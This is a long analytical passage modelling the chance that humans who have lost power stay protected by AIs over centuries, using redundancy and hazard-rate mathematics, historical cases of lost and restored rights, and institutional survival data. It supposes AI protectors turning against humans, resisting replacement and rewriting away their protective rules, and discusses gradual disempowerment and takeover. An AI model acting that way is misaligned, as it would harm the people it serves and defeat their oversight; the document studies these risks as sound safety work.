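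Two protectors may be enough for lasting protection if each is getting safer by itself. A single protector with a hazard of 1/(100 + t) in year t is certain to fail eventually. With two independent protectors, the chance that both fail in year t is 1/(100 + t)². These chances add up to about 0.01 over all years, so humans have a 99 percent chance of never losing both at once. Sandberg and Armstrong show more generally that adding a single copy can give a system whose risk falls in proportion to 1/t a chance of lasting forever.

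These results assume that somebody replaces each failed copy promptly. Without replacement, both protectors in the last example would eventually fail, leaving humans unprotected even if the failures came in different centuries. To replace a protector that had stopped treating humans well, the remaining protectors would have to persuade or force it to resume, or bring in a new one. Unlike a dead hard drive, an AI that had turned against humans might resist replacement.

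Redundancy also works only if one surviving copy is enough. Eubanks notes that this holds for data but not for an original oil painting. Protecting humans could be like either case. If the danger is that everyone stops providing food, one willing provider may be able to feed everybody. If the danger is a deliberate attack, nine friendly AIs may not be able to stop a tenth from releasing a lethal pathogen, and adding AIs would then raise the risk. With ten independent AIs, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of launching an attack that the rest could not stop, the yearly risk is 9.6 percent.

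### Failures that protectors share

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, but the owner can make up for partial dependence by adding more copies. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a group in which some copies always fail together and the others fail independently. The copies that fail together count as only one. If five of ten copies fail together, the group is as safe as six independent copies. With a 50 percent yearly risk for each copy, the chance of losing all ten in a year is 1.6 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if all were independent.

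Adding copies doesn't reduce a constant risk of something like Eubanks's comet, which destroys them all at once, so extra copies soon stop helping. Suppose each protector has a 1 percent chance of turning against humans in a given year. With three independent protectors, the chance that all of them turn in the same year is one in a million. If a shared cause of failure also has a yearly chance of one in a million, the total risk is about two in a million. A fourth protector lowers the total to 1.01 in a million, and adding more would barely lower it further because the shared risk remains.

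Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared causes of loss to dominate in practice. Some lie inside the system, such as a fault in the process that detects and replaces lost copies. They suggest running several independent replacement processes, with a further process to repair those. Other shared causes come from outside and limit how much protection copies can give. Adding copies may even create a shared danger, since a large collection of backups could attract terrorists.

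Many separate protectors of humans would probably have a lot in common. AIs may share training data, designs, hardware suppliers and an economy that rewards the same behaviour. If keeping humans in comfort becomes expensive, it may become expensive for all of them at once. The number of companies or governments that currently treat humans well is therefore weak evidence of long-run safety. For protection to last, the cumulative hazard from the causes they share must also be finite.

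If the protectors share nearly everything, they are close to what Eubanks calls a "single intelligent system". Such a system has no independent copies to fall back on, so it can reduce its risk only by getting better at predicting and controlling threats. It must also predict its own behavior. Eubanks imagines a robot that has a rule against self-destruction but can rewrite its own rules. A rewrite made for good reasons could eventually lead the robot to drop that rule. He argues from Turing's halting problem (the result that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop) that no general method could rule this out for all such robots.

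A rule to protect humans would face the same danger in a system that rewrites itself. But Eubanks's argument doesn't show that any particular system will drop the rule, and he accepts that engineers can sometimes prove what a specific program will do. A protector could refuse to change itself without such a proof. If it kept changing itself forever, the chance of a mistaken proof would also have to fall fast enough from one change to the next for the protection to last.

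## Losses that can be reversed and losses that cannot

Premise 4 of the long-run argument is that protection never returns once it has ended. This is obvious for extinction but needs an argument for other losses, because some groups have lost legal protection and later regained it. If protection can return, the survival probability leaves out something important, because it covers only unbroken protection.

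### Protection that comes and goes

A *Markov chain* models something that moves between a fixed set of conditions, with chances that depend only on its present condition. The simplest chain for this subject has two conditions, protected and unprotected. Let h be the yearly hazard rate, as before, and m the yearly chance of regaining protection. Premise 4 is that m is zero.

If h is 1 percent and m is 5 percent, a protected period lasts 100 years on average and an unprotected one lasts 20. Humans then spend about 100 of every 120 years protected, or 83 percent of the time. In general, the long-run share of time spent protected is m/(h + m). The chance that humans are protected at a given date starts at 100 percent, falls to 84 percent within 50 years, and then hardly changes.

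At these rates, the chance of a thousand years of unbroken protection is about 0.004 percent, but the chance that humans are protected in the thousandth year is 83 percent. Someone who knew only the first number would badly misjudge what life would probably be like in that year.

The 83 percent can mislead too, because it depends only on the ratio between the two rates. An annual loss rate of 0.01 percent and a recovery rate of 0.05 percent give the same share, but the average unprotected period lasts 2,000 years, so recovery would come far too late for anyone alive when protection ended.

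The chance of recovery may also shrink the longer humans go without protection, perhaps because potential rescuers get used to the new situation. If it shrinks fast enough, some losses are never reversed, just as protection can last forever if the hazard of losing it falls fast enough. Suppose m, the yearly chance of recovery, starts at 5 percent and halves every 20 unprotected years. The yearly chances then add up to a finite total, about 1.44, and 24 percent of losses are never reversed.

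The long-run argument therefore does not need premise 4 in its full strength. If losses keep occurring at a constant rate and each has a fixed chance of being permanent, that chance works like a hazard floor, and a permanent loss will eventually occur.

### When some losses end in extinction

The model can also include extinction as a third condition, which humans can enter only while unprotected, at a rate of 1 percent a year. Restoration and extinction are then *competing risks*, meaning that whichever happens first determines how the loss of protection ends. If the restoration rate is 5 percent a year, five losses in six end in restoration and one in six ends in extinction.

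On average, humans lose protection six times, and the last loss ends in extinction. Each loss comes after an average of 100 protected years and is followed by an average of about 16.7 unprotected ones, so the mean time to extinction is 6 × 116.7, or 700 years. Without restoration, it would be 200 years, 100 protected and 100 unprotected. In general, if humans start out protected and x is the extinction rate, the mean time to extinction is (h + m + x)/(hx).

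The table shows the chance that humans are still alive at three dates, with h and x both at 1 percent.

| Yearly restoration rate | Mean time to extinction | Alive after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 years | 74% | 0.05% | 4 × 10⁻⁴² |
| 5% | 700 years | 88% | 24% | 0.00005% |
| 50% | 5,200 years | 98% | 83% | 15% |

Restoration greatly raises the probability that humans survive a thousand years. But in every row that probability eventually falls to zero, because humans face the same risk each time they lose protection. They have a chance of surviving forever only if some rate in the chain improves fast enough.

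If the hazard rate starts at 1 percent and halves every 50 years, as in the earlier example, protection has a 49 percent chance of never failing. If five in six failures are also reversed, humans have at least an 89 percent chance of never going extinct.

Alternatively, losses could continue at the same rate but become less deadly. Suppose the first loss has a 1/6 chance of ending in extinction, and each later loss is half as dangerous as the one before. Humans then have about a 70 percent chance of surviving forever, even though protection keeps failing. If the danger shrinks more slowly, from 1/6 to 1/7 to 1/8 and so on, extinction is certain.

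All of this assumes an interval in which someone could step in, and a sudden attack might leave none. If half of all losses killed everyone at once, the mean time to extinction would drop from 700 years to 186, and even instant recovery from the other half could raise it only to 200 years. How protection ends may therefore matter more for human survival than how good the rescuers are.

### Why powerless people might not recover

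Kulveit and colleagues give the main reason to think m might be close to zero once people have lost power. They grant that past societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but argue that those societies still relied on people. That reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs.

They illustrate this with the security forces. Soldiers and police come from the population, so if a government harms too much of that population, its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both checks, and AI surveillance might let a state stop unrest before it puts pressure on the government.

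History supports this argument less strongly than it seems to. Slavery in the French colonies depended on human labour throughout, yet it lasted from the seventeenth century until 1848, with one partial interruption. Workers have leverage when their masters need their labour, but that need also gives the masters a motive to hold them by force. AIs that had no use for human labour would lack that motive, though they would also lack a reason to keep the workers alive. The end of dependence could therefore remove one cause of abuse while lowering the chain's recovery rate and raising its extinction rate.

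Other writers argue that the loss of power could itself become hard to undo. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an "irreversible entanglement", in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost too much for institutions to justify. The paper leaves open where that threshold lies, but suggests that it probably depends on how fast AI improves and how much institutions have already delegated.

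*The enrichment paradox* (2026) quantifies a similar idea in a model where human skills decline through disuse. Recovery takes 28 units of time if the leftover capacity to relearn is 0.25, and 77.8 units if it is 0.01. The paper calls dependence "practically irreversible" when institutions retain very little of this capacity, but at 0.01 recovery still happens, taking 2.8 times as long as at 0.25. If the rate at which protection is restored fell by the same factor, from 5 to 1.8 percent a year, the mean time to extinction in the three-condition chain would fall from 700 years to 380.

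These works are about people regaining skills or control, but people could regain protection without either. So permanent disempowerment does not establish premise 4 unless no one else is able and willing to help them.

### Who else could restore protection

Help could come from other AIs, from a rival state, or from the original protectors if they changed their minds. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and remain competitive. Such delegates might keep pressing for better treatment after people could no longer do so.

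A rescuer can restore protection only if it is not disabled by whatever made the original protector fail. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's past resilience to its many separate parts, which did not all tend to fail for the same reasons. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the institutions and infrastructure that prevent a catastrophe may also be needed for recovery. If so, the event that ends protection may damage the means of restoring it. A recovery rate estimated from mild losses would then be too high for severe ones, which are also the most likely to end in extinction.

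A rescuer also needs a reason to act. A few historical cases in which protection returned can show whose power restored it, but not how often this happens, because they exclude groups that never recovered.

### Slavery restored and abolished again in Guadeloupe

Enslaved people in the French colony of Guadeloupe gained their freedom in 1794, lost it in 1802 and regained it in 1848. They had few rights at the start, but the colonies depended on their labour to produce sugar, coffee and cotton for export. Régent (2015), in *Préjugé de couleur, esclavage et citoyennetés dans les colonies françaises (1789-1848)*, puts the enslaved share of the population in 1789 at 84 percent in Guadeloupe and 89 percent in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti.

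Their freedom began with a revolt in Saint-Domingue in 1791. French officials there could not contain it and were also at war with Britain, so they proclaimed general freedom in 1793. The government in Paris extended that freedom to all the colonies the next year. The teaching dossier *1802, le rétablissement de l'esclavage* (Fondation pour la mémoire de l'esclavage, 2021) quotes the reasons Napoleon Bonaparte gave his Council of State in August 1800 for leaving this freedom in place. He said that Saint-Domingue would belong to the English if its Black population had no stake in French rule, and that they might make less sugar but would serve as soldiers when needed.

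Peace with Britain removed that reason. A preliminary agreement in October 1801 opened the Atlantic to French fleets, and Bonaparte sent 3,600 soldiers to Guadeloupe and 20,000 to Saint-Domingue, according to Fondation Napoléon's *Napoléon et la Guadeloupe* (2020). The teaching dossier puts the Saint-Domingue force at over 30,000. France restored slavery in Guadeloupe in July 1802. In Saint-Domingue, former slaves defeated the French army in November 1803 and founded an independent state.

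Rivalry between two great powers helped protect people whom neither valued for their own sake, and the protection ended soon after the rivals made peace. Humans who relied on competition between AIs would face the same danger if the AIs settled their differences.

A protector that changes its mind may regret only the harm to its own interests. Bonaparte's later reflections did not help the people he had re-enslaved. In exile he called the attempt to subdue Saint-Domingue by force a great mistake, but according to the dossier he never regretted restoring slavery. He abolished the slave trade in 1815 to satisfy the British.

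After France re-enslaved people in 1802, slavery lasted another 46 years (Dusenbury 2016, *Slavery and the Revolutionary Histories of 1848*). Most of the adults re-enslaved that year can't have lived to see it end. A model that records the end of slavery as one completed recovery treats the group as a single long-lived person.

In Ohio University's *Slavery Emancipation*, the historian Lawrence Jennings attributes the second abolition directly to the revolution of February 1848 in Paris. Before the revolution, the French abolitionist society had little public support, the government opposed reform, and most planters wanted delay. Jennings thinks slavery would have continued for several more years without the revolution. It brought abolitionists into office, and one of them, Victor Schoelcher, persuaded the colonial minister not to wait for an elected assembly.

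The dates also show that enslaved people's own resistance brought emancipation forward by about two months in Martinique and Guadeloupe. The decree of 27 April was due to take effect two months after it reached each colony. It arrived in the Caribbean in early June, so it would have freed people there in early August. But on 22 May the authorities in Martinique fired on a demonstration, killing 65 to 70 slaves, and the demonstrators retaliated. The governor proclaimed freedom the next day. Guadeloupe's governor followed four days later because he feared a similar revolt. In Guiana, where there was no unrest, slavery lasted until 10 August.

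On this evidence the revolt brought freedom forward by about ten weeks, but the threat of revolt had probably had a larger effect. Dusenbury writes that Schoelcher, who had studied the rising in Saint-Domingue, feared that any delay would set off another. *The abolition of slavery. 1848*, an essay from the French national library (BnF), also stresses the fear of a second Haiti, alongside moral campaigning, and finds that the colonies' economic decline does not explain the decision to abolish slavery.

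The case therefore gives people with no power at all little reason to expect that lost protection would be restored. Those who regained their freedom could still revolt, and their allies in Paris had reason to fear that they would. The restored protection was also incomplete. The state paid former owners 120 million francs and former slaves nothing, and new labour obligations limited the freedom of the new citizens.

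### Citizenship taken and returned in Algeria

The Jews of Algeria had less power of their own. They were a minority of about 140,000, and most had held French citizenship under the Crémieux decree of 1870. The Vichy government, which ruled France in collaboration with Germany, cancelled the decree in October 1940. Officials then excluded Jews from certain professions, limited their places at universities and confiscated property, as the historian Trimbur recounts in *Le décret Crémieux*.

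Allied troops landed in Algeria in November 1942, but Algeria's Jews did not regain their citizenship until October 1943. The French general Henri Giraud annulled Vichy's laws in March but deliberately did not restore the Crémieux decree, calling it unequal. It had never covered Algeria's Muslims. American officials did not want to upset Giraud or his officers, and the Allies did not consider the matter a priority. Campaigners in Algeria and the United States kept up the pressure. A news report from the time, JTA's *Cremieux Decree Restored; 140,000 Jews in Algeria Restored to French Citizenship*, credits liberals, including Charles de Gaulle, with the restoration.

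Algerian Jews tried to help themselves, with little success. Some took a leading part in the uprising that accompanied the landing, and Giraud's administration punished them for it. Veteran status had allowed some older Jewish men to remain citizens under Vichy, and it was one of the group's few routes back to protection. The administration put young Jewish men into labour battalions to keep them from gaining it.

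Protection was restored mainly through the power of the Allies, who had landed in North Africa to fight a war and took nearly a year to deal with the decree. This is the more hopeful precedent for people without power, because it suggests that they could regain protection as a by-product of a conflict between stronger parties. But the Allied governments needed soldiers and votes, and campaigners could appeal to a public that those governments had to take seriously. AIs that did not depend on people would need some other reason to restore protection, such as a concern for humans that they had kept when other AIs lost it.

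## Estimating the risk from uncertain rates and the records of past institutions

The examples so far have used hazards such as 1 percent a year for easy calculation, but nobody knows the real rate for humans who depend on AIs. Applying the long-run argument therefore means either spreading belief over several possible rates or looking for a rate in the history of institutions that people have relied on. Both methods can produce an estimated risk that falls with time, even if no protector becomes more reliable.

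### Averaging over several possible rates

Suppose someone is 80 percent confident that the yearly hazard is a constant 1 percent, and 20 percent confident that it is a constant one in a million. For that person, the survival probability after T years is

S(T) = 0.8 × 0.99^T + 0.2 × 0.999999^T

The probability that protection survives is 49 percent after a century, 20.0 percent after 1,000 years and 19.8 percent after 10,000. It barely falls after year 1,000 because protection has almost certainly ended by then if the rate is 1 percent, and the cumulative risk is still small at year 10,000 if the rate is one in a million.

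Averaging the two rates instead would understate the chance that protection lasts 1,000 years by a factor of about 600. The average is 0.8 percent a year, and at that constant rate the chance is 0.03 percent.

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Martin Weitzman (1998) found the same mistake in how economists valued the distant future. He asked what a benefit centuries away is worth today when future interest rates are unknown, and showed that one should average the discount factors (the present value of a future dollar at each possible rate) rather than the rates. Since a discount factor shrinks exponentially, just as a survival probability does under a constant hazard, his proof also works for hazards.

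The *effective hazard rate* is the hazard rate implied by the averaged survival curve. It is the chance of loss in the coming year for someone who holds this mixture of beliefs and knows that protection has lasted so far. In the example, it starts at 0.8 percent and falls to 0.59 percent after 100 years, 0.026 percent after 500, and about three in a million after 1,000, because each year of survival is evidence against the higher rate.

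Weitzman's proof also shows how fast the effective rate falls. If the possible rates are constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to their variance, with each rate weighted by its probability at that time. It drops quickly while two very different rates are both plausible, and levels off once the lowest rate has nearly all the probability.

Most people would give some probability to more than two rates. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered people waiting for a reward that might never arrive. If the risk is constant and known, they should discount the reward exponentially, but people in experiments behave as though the risk falls the longer they wait. According to Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, Sozou's explanation is that people do not know the rate and give it an exponential distribution, in which low rates are more probable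 than high ones.

If the mean of that distribution is 1 percent a year, the density of belief at rate h is 100 × exp(−100h). Multiplying this by the survival probability exp(−hT) and integrating over all values of h gives

S(T) = 100/(100 + T)

This is the same curve that a hazard of 1/(100 + t) produced in the discussion of declining risks. Someone who is sure that the danger is shrinking can therefore agree on the survival probability at every date with someone who is sure that it is constant but unsure how large it is. They could not find out who was right by watching a single protector, however long they watched.

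The table compares four beliefs about a constant yearly hazard.

| Belief about the hazard | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | practically 0 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 2%, all equally likely | 43% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Exponential distribution, mean 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 80% on 1%, 20% on one in a million | 49% | 20% | 20% | 7% |

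The differences over long periods come almost entirely from how much probability each belief gives to hazard rates close to zero, and the average rate hardly matters. Someone who holds the exponential belief gives only about a 1 in 10,000 chance to a hazard rate below one in a million per year, and their estimate of the chance of surviving a million years is also about 1 in 10,000.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works through the case in which all hazard rates up to some maximum are equally likely, and adds a condition that matters for premise 3. If someone is certain that the rate is above some fixed positive number, the averaged survival curve eventually goes back to falling exponentially. The belief in the last row of the table has such a floor, at one in a million, and gives a survival probability of about 1 in 110,000 at ten million years.

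### Why uncertainty weakens the argument without making anyone safer

When the hazard rate is uncertain, calling loss nearly certain requires confidence that the rate is not negligible. Someone who gives 20 percent credence to a hazard that is negligible over the period in question cannot consistently put the chance of loss much above 80 percent. To call loss within 10,000 years 95 percent likely, a person must give a combined credence of less than about 5 percent to all such negligible hazards. The observation that the risk cannot be exactly zero is not enough to justify that much confidence about the long-run behaviour of AIs that don't yet exist.

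Whether this reply works depends on the time horizon. At a constant hazard of one in a million a year, the chance that protection fails is about 1% over 10,000 years, but failure is nearly certain over ten million. Over an endless future, the reply fails for every belief in the table, because none of them includes any probability that the hazard's total over all time is finite.

Becoming less certain about the hazard rate can raise the estimated chance of survival without making humans any safer. Suppose the true rate is 1 percent a year, and someone who was sure of it adopts the 80/20 belief. Their estimate of survival to year 1,000 rises from 0.004 percent to 20 percent, though the humans and whoever protects them are the same as before. The 20 percent figure is also wrong in both possible worlds, because the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000 in one and 99.9 percent in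 the other. Similarly, an average life expectancy would not comfort a patient waiting to hear whether a tumour is harmless or fatal.

The 20 percent credence in the low rate also needs some justification. A pessimist who gives the low rate 1 percent credence gets a survival probability of about 1 percent at 1,000 years, and would call loss near-certain. The pessimist and the optimist then disagree about how much credence to give rates near zero, where experience helps least.

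A long record of good treatment would help to settle this, but slowly. Ord connects the problem to a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who started by treating every chance of failure from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Under this rule, after n years without a loss, the chance of losing protection in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the odds of another n good years are roughly even. A thousand years of protection would therefore justify roughly even odds on another thousand, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of another million.

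Under this pattern, called the Lindy effect, the longer something has lasted, the longer one should expect it to continue. Ord stresses that the thing itself need not improve: "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." The effect can appear even while the object is getting worse. If the hazard grows as a fixed power of time, and someone is unsure only about its scale, their effective hazard still falls in the long run. So a protector could become a little less reliable every year while reasonable people became more confident in it. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for humans in old age.

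A protector's goodwill might also wander up and down with no overall trend until it drops below some minimum and protection ends. Ord describes such a model and credits it to the writer Nassim Taleb. In this model, anything that has lasted t years has even odds of lasting about another 3t years, because it has probably wandered well away from the minimum. However, it is certain to reach the minimum eventually.

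### How a group can look safer as it ages

Records of past institutions are ambiguous in the same way, because some institutions are more fragile than others. The fragile ones tend to fail early, so the ones that reach old age are mostly sturdy.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) shows how far this can mislead, using an example with two groups. One group makes up 80 percent of the population at the start and has a constant hazard of 6 percent a year, while the other has a constant hazard of 1 percent. An observer who cannot tell the groups apart sees a combined hazard of 5 percent at first. It falls to 3.7 percent by year 25, 2.2 percent by year 50 and 1.4 percent by year 75, when more than nine in ten survivors belong to the safer group. Vaupel and Yashin apply this to released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Perhaps each of them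 is settling down, or perhaps some were always going to reoffend and did so early, leaving those who never posed much risk.

This sorting can also hide decay. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, found that standard life tables underestimate how fast individuals age because they ignore differences in frailty. People who reach ninety were already less frail than average at seventy, so comparing them with all seventy-year-olds understates the effect of ageing. Similarly, the records for one type of institution might show a steady or falling risk even if every institution of that type were decaying.

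The early record of a system with backup protectors can mislead in the opposite direction. Vaupel and Yashin describe a machine that runs as long as either of two parts works, where the parts have constant hazards of 10 and 5 percent a year and nobody replaces a failed one. The machine's hazard starts at zero, because both parts would have to fail at once. After about 14 years it passes 5 percent, and from then on the machine is riskier than the better part would be alone, because it may be running on only the worse part. If two AIs protected humans in this way and neither could be replaced, a few decades without a loss would be weak evidence about what came next.

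If individual institutions grow safer with age, a new one will become safer as it survives. If the average risk falls only because fragile institutions fail first, a new one starts with the original average risk, however safe the surviving old ones are. An AI-run order that had just taken over would be a new institution. If it covered the whole world, there would also be no others to outlast it, and humans' protection would depend on whether that one order was fragile.

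### Constitutions, democracies and empires

In the largest study of this kind, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) built a historical data set covering many countries to study why constitutions end. They found that only half last more than nineteen years. Political and social crises raise the risk that a constitution will end, and some design features can lower it substantially.

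A constant hazard of 3.6 percent a year would give constitutions a median life of nineteen years, but the actual hazard may not be constant. At that constant rate, 31 percent of constitutions would die in their first ten years, so we should expect many early deaths even if age makes no difference. Ginsburg's remark that "There is a lot of infant mortality," quoted in a University of Illinois press release when the project covered some 760 constitutions, could therefore describe a constant hazard as well as one that starts high and then falls.

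Very old constitutions do not settle the question either. According to later work by Ginsburg and Melton, reported in The Local, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100. At a constant hazard of 3.6 percent a year, about 2.6 percent would reach 100, or 23 out of 900. But many of the 900 were too new to have reached that age. If fewer than about 540 were old enough, more reached 100 than that constant hazard would imply. The risk would then probably fall with age, though sorting could explain the fall.

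Milan Svolik's *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008) allows for sorting among democracies by separating those that survive because they have consolidated from those that have only been lucky so far. Nobody can observe directly which group a democracy belongs to, so Svolik estimates this from how long democracies last and from each country's characteristics. He found that economic development, the type of executive and the country's authoritarian past affected whether a democracy consolidated, but had no effect on when an unconsolidated one collapsed.

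Svolik's later paper, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), uses a model to look for a point in a democracy's life at which the risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. It separates military coups from takeovers by incumbent leaders, and finds such a drop only for coups. Speaking of a single hazard for an institution can therefore be misleading, since one danger can fade with age while another remains. This matters for people without power because what they have most to fear is that whoever is already in charge will change.

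Treisman (2021) used all the historical data he could get to estimate the hazard that particular countries return to authoritarian rule. He found that democracy is more likely to survive in countries that are wealthy or have a long democratic history. The link with a long history fits equally well with the idea that democracy becomes a habit and the idea that some countries were always better suited to democracy and therefore have longer histories of it.

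Studies of older states differ on whether the risk of collapse changes with age. Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, examined empires over more than three thousand years and found that their lifetimes fit a constant hazard, meaning that an old empire was as likely to collapse as a young one. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states and found that the hazard rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off.

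A rising hazard curve is better evidence of real change than a falling one. Mixing institutions with different constant hazards can only make the combined hazard fall, as Weitzman's variance formula shows, so sorting alone cannot produce the rise that Scheffer and colleagues found. Either many of the states were becoming more fragile, or the data are flawed, for instance because short-lived states left fewer traces. The flat curve for empires may also be a sign of decay. Empires surely differed in how fragile they were, so sorting should have made the curve fall unless something was raising the hazard of individual empires.

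In the historical records, the hazard of a coup drops as a democracy ages, the hazard for empires is constant, and the hazard for premodern states rises over their first two centuries. These records don't establish a general law that institutions become safer or decay with age.

### A recent dispute about AI agents

The same problem arises in tests of AI agents, where researchers can repeat the experiment. The research organisation METR gives agents tasks, measures each task's length by how long a human needs to do it, and records how often the agents succeed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that success fell with length roughly as if an agent had a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be 0.32 times the length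 at which it succeeds half the time. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted ratio given the noise.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter k is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. He found that k was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate, because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

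Ord (2025) warned in a footnote that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and that mixing them would make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if the fitted curve has k below 1, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and no amount of data from single attempts can show which.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks show how much the tasks differ in difficulty for an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If every attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success, the agent will succeed twice in a row on 25 percent of the tasks, but if it can always do half the tasks and never do the rest, it will succeed twice on 50 percent. Zhao uses the agreement between attempts to work out how the hazard changes within a task.

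The method gave no evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, it suggested that the hazard rises on average. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed real people doing. The method also assumes that a ten-minute task is like the first ten minutes of a longer one, which these data cannot test. In less than two years, analyses of the same kind of data have supported a constant hazard, a falling one and, tentatively, a rising one, even though thousands of repeated attempts were available.

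Historians have far less evidence. The closest they have to repeated attempts is a country that has had several constitutions or periods of democracy. Its later attempts are not independent of the earlier ones, because the people who write a second constitution remember how the first one failed. A single worldwide order run by AIs would give them only one attempt to study.

### How far the records apply to people without power

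These studies measure when institutions end, not when people lose protection. The US Constitution has been in force since 1789 and is the oldest in the world, so a study of constitutions would count it as a success throughout, even though slavery was legal in parts of the country for the first 76 years. The end of an institution can also leave people better off. Some subjects of an empire may be better off after it collapses, and a country that replaces its constitution may protect people better under the new one.

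Ginsburg and Melton attribute the long life of Norway's constitution largely to how easily Norwegians can amend it. Easy amendment helps a constitution keep a government working, but it is a danger to people who depend on one particular promise in the document, because that promise could be removed and the constitution would still be recorded as surviving.

The institutions in these records also depended on the people they governed. Some fell to revolts or elections, and others to foreign conquest or quarrels within the elite. A population with no power would cause fewer of these failures, which might make the institutions governing it last longer. But an institution could outlast every past empire and still treat humans badly, so its stability would help them only if it protected them from the start and kept doing so. A figure such as 3.6 percent a year therefore can't be applied to the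 protection of powerless humans, and it is hard to tell whether it would be too high or too low.

The records are also far too short to answer the question. By a common statistical rule of thumb, after N years without a failure, one can be about 95 percent confident that the yearly hazard is below 3/N. If all 900 constitutions had the same hazard and each had lasted a century without failing, their combined record of 90,000 years would rule out only hazards above about one in 30,000. At that rate, protection would still have a 96 percent chance of ending within 100,000 years. Ruling out hazards above one in a million would require a combined three million years without a failure, and real constitutions have often failed.

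The lessons that carry over from past institutions mostly concern the shape of the risk. Svolik's finding about incumbents is the most useful, though it comes from new democracies and gives no rate for anything else. Protecting a group from outside attack is a separate problem from protecting it from its protector, and success with the first is poor evidence about the second. Better evidence would come from a study of groups that could not vote, revolt or withhold their labour. It would follow each group from the start of its good treatment until that treatment ended, and would include groups that later disappeared.

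## Forces that raise or lower the risk once humans lack power

Under premise 2 of the long-run argument, every period carries some chance that humans lose their protection, and under premise 3 this chance never falls below a floor. Neither premise includes a cause, but the chance can stay above a floor only if something keeps threatening humans at a rate that doesn't dwindle toward zero. Scarce land, rivalry between states, drifting values and coups could each end protection, and these dangers would change in different ways over time.

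### Scarce land and energy

In an interview with 80,000 Hours on 21 August 2025, Duvenaud described a long comfortable period that ends when the machine economy has doubled so many times that it runs short of a basic resource. He had no strong view on which resource, but suggested land or power. From then on, humans and machines compete for that resource.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pressure in economic terms. AIs may outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, so people may be unable to afford necessities even while total output grows. Duvenaud imagines a household that has happily opted out of the economy and lives on an acre of land. That land and its sunlight could instead support perhaps millions of virtual minds, and the surrounding society might come to see the household as "criminally decadent".

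If the machine economy's energy use doubled at a steady rate, energy would become scarce suddenly. An economy that starts with one ten-thousandth of the Earth's available energy and doubles its use every ten years still uses less than 1 percent after 60 years. It reaches the limit after about 133 years, and ten years before that, half the energy is still unused.

Duvenaud's account describes a rising hazard. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.01 percent for the first 130 years and 2 percent once scarcity sets in. Protection then has a 13 percent chance of lasting 230 years, whereas projecting the early rate forward would give 98 percent. Most of the difference comes from the large later risk rather than from tiny risks compounding. If the account is right, it is more alarming than the constant-hazard argument, but it depends on scarcity arriving and on humans being unable to pay.

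Humans could lose their land without anyone breaking the law. Duvenaud points to property taxes, which already push some older people out of houses bigger than they need. If a household's income stays fixed, its land tax starts at 5 percent of that income, and land values rise 3 percent a year, the tax exceeds the whole income after about a century.

Duvenaud concedes that humans might collect a small rent forever, but this leaves open what form the rent would take. A fixed sum would eventually buy almost nothing as scarcity raised prices. A fixed share of the land would still feed people however expensive land became, so the hazard from scarcity would stop rising for as long as others respected that share.

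### Care that gets cheaper while land gets dearer

Wiblin suggested in the interview that humans would have secured such a share long before land ran short. The Earth has a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so AIs would give up almost nothing by leaving part of it to humans. Duvenaud asked who humans would be making this deal with. He compared humans to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified city government that valued monkeys could protect their forest. But if the city spreads plot by plot, somebody eventually lives next to the forest, has children and wants the last of the land.

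Wiblin was comparing the cost of a human reserve with everything the AIs own, while Duvenaud was looking at the price of an additional plot of land. The reserve's share of wealth can fall while the price of land rises. If total wealth grows a thousandfold, mostly in space, and land on Earth becomes ten times more expensive, the reserve takes up a hundredth of its former share of wealth, but a neighbour who wants to build on it has ten times as much to gain. A single authority could base its decision on the falling share, but separate landowners would each respond to the rising price, so whether the hazard rises or falls depends partly on who decides. It also depends on growth happening off Earth, because if the economy stays on Earth and land limits it, the reserve's share of wealth may not fall.

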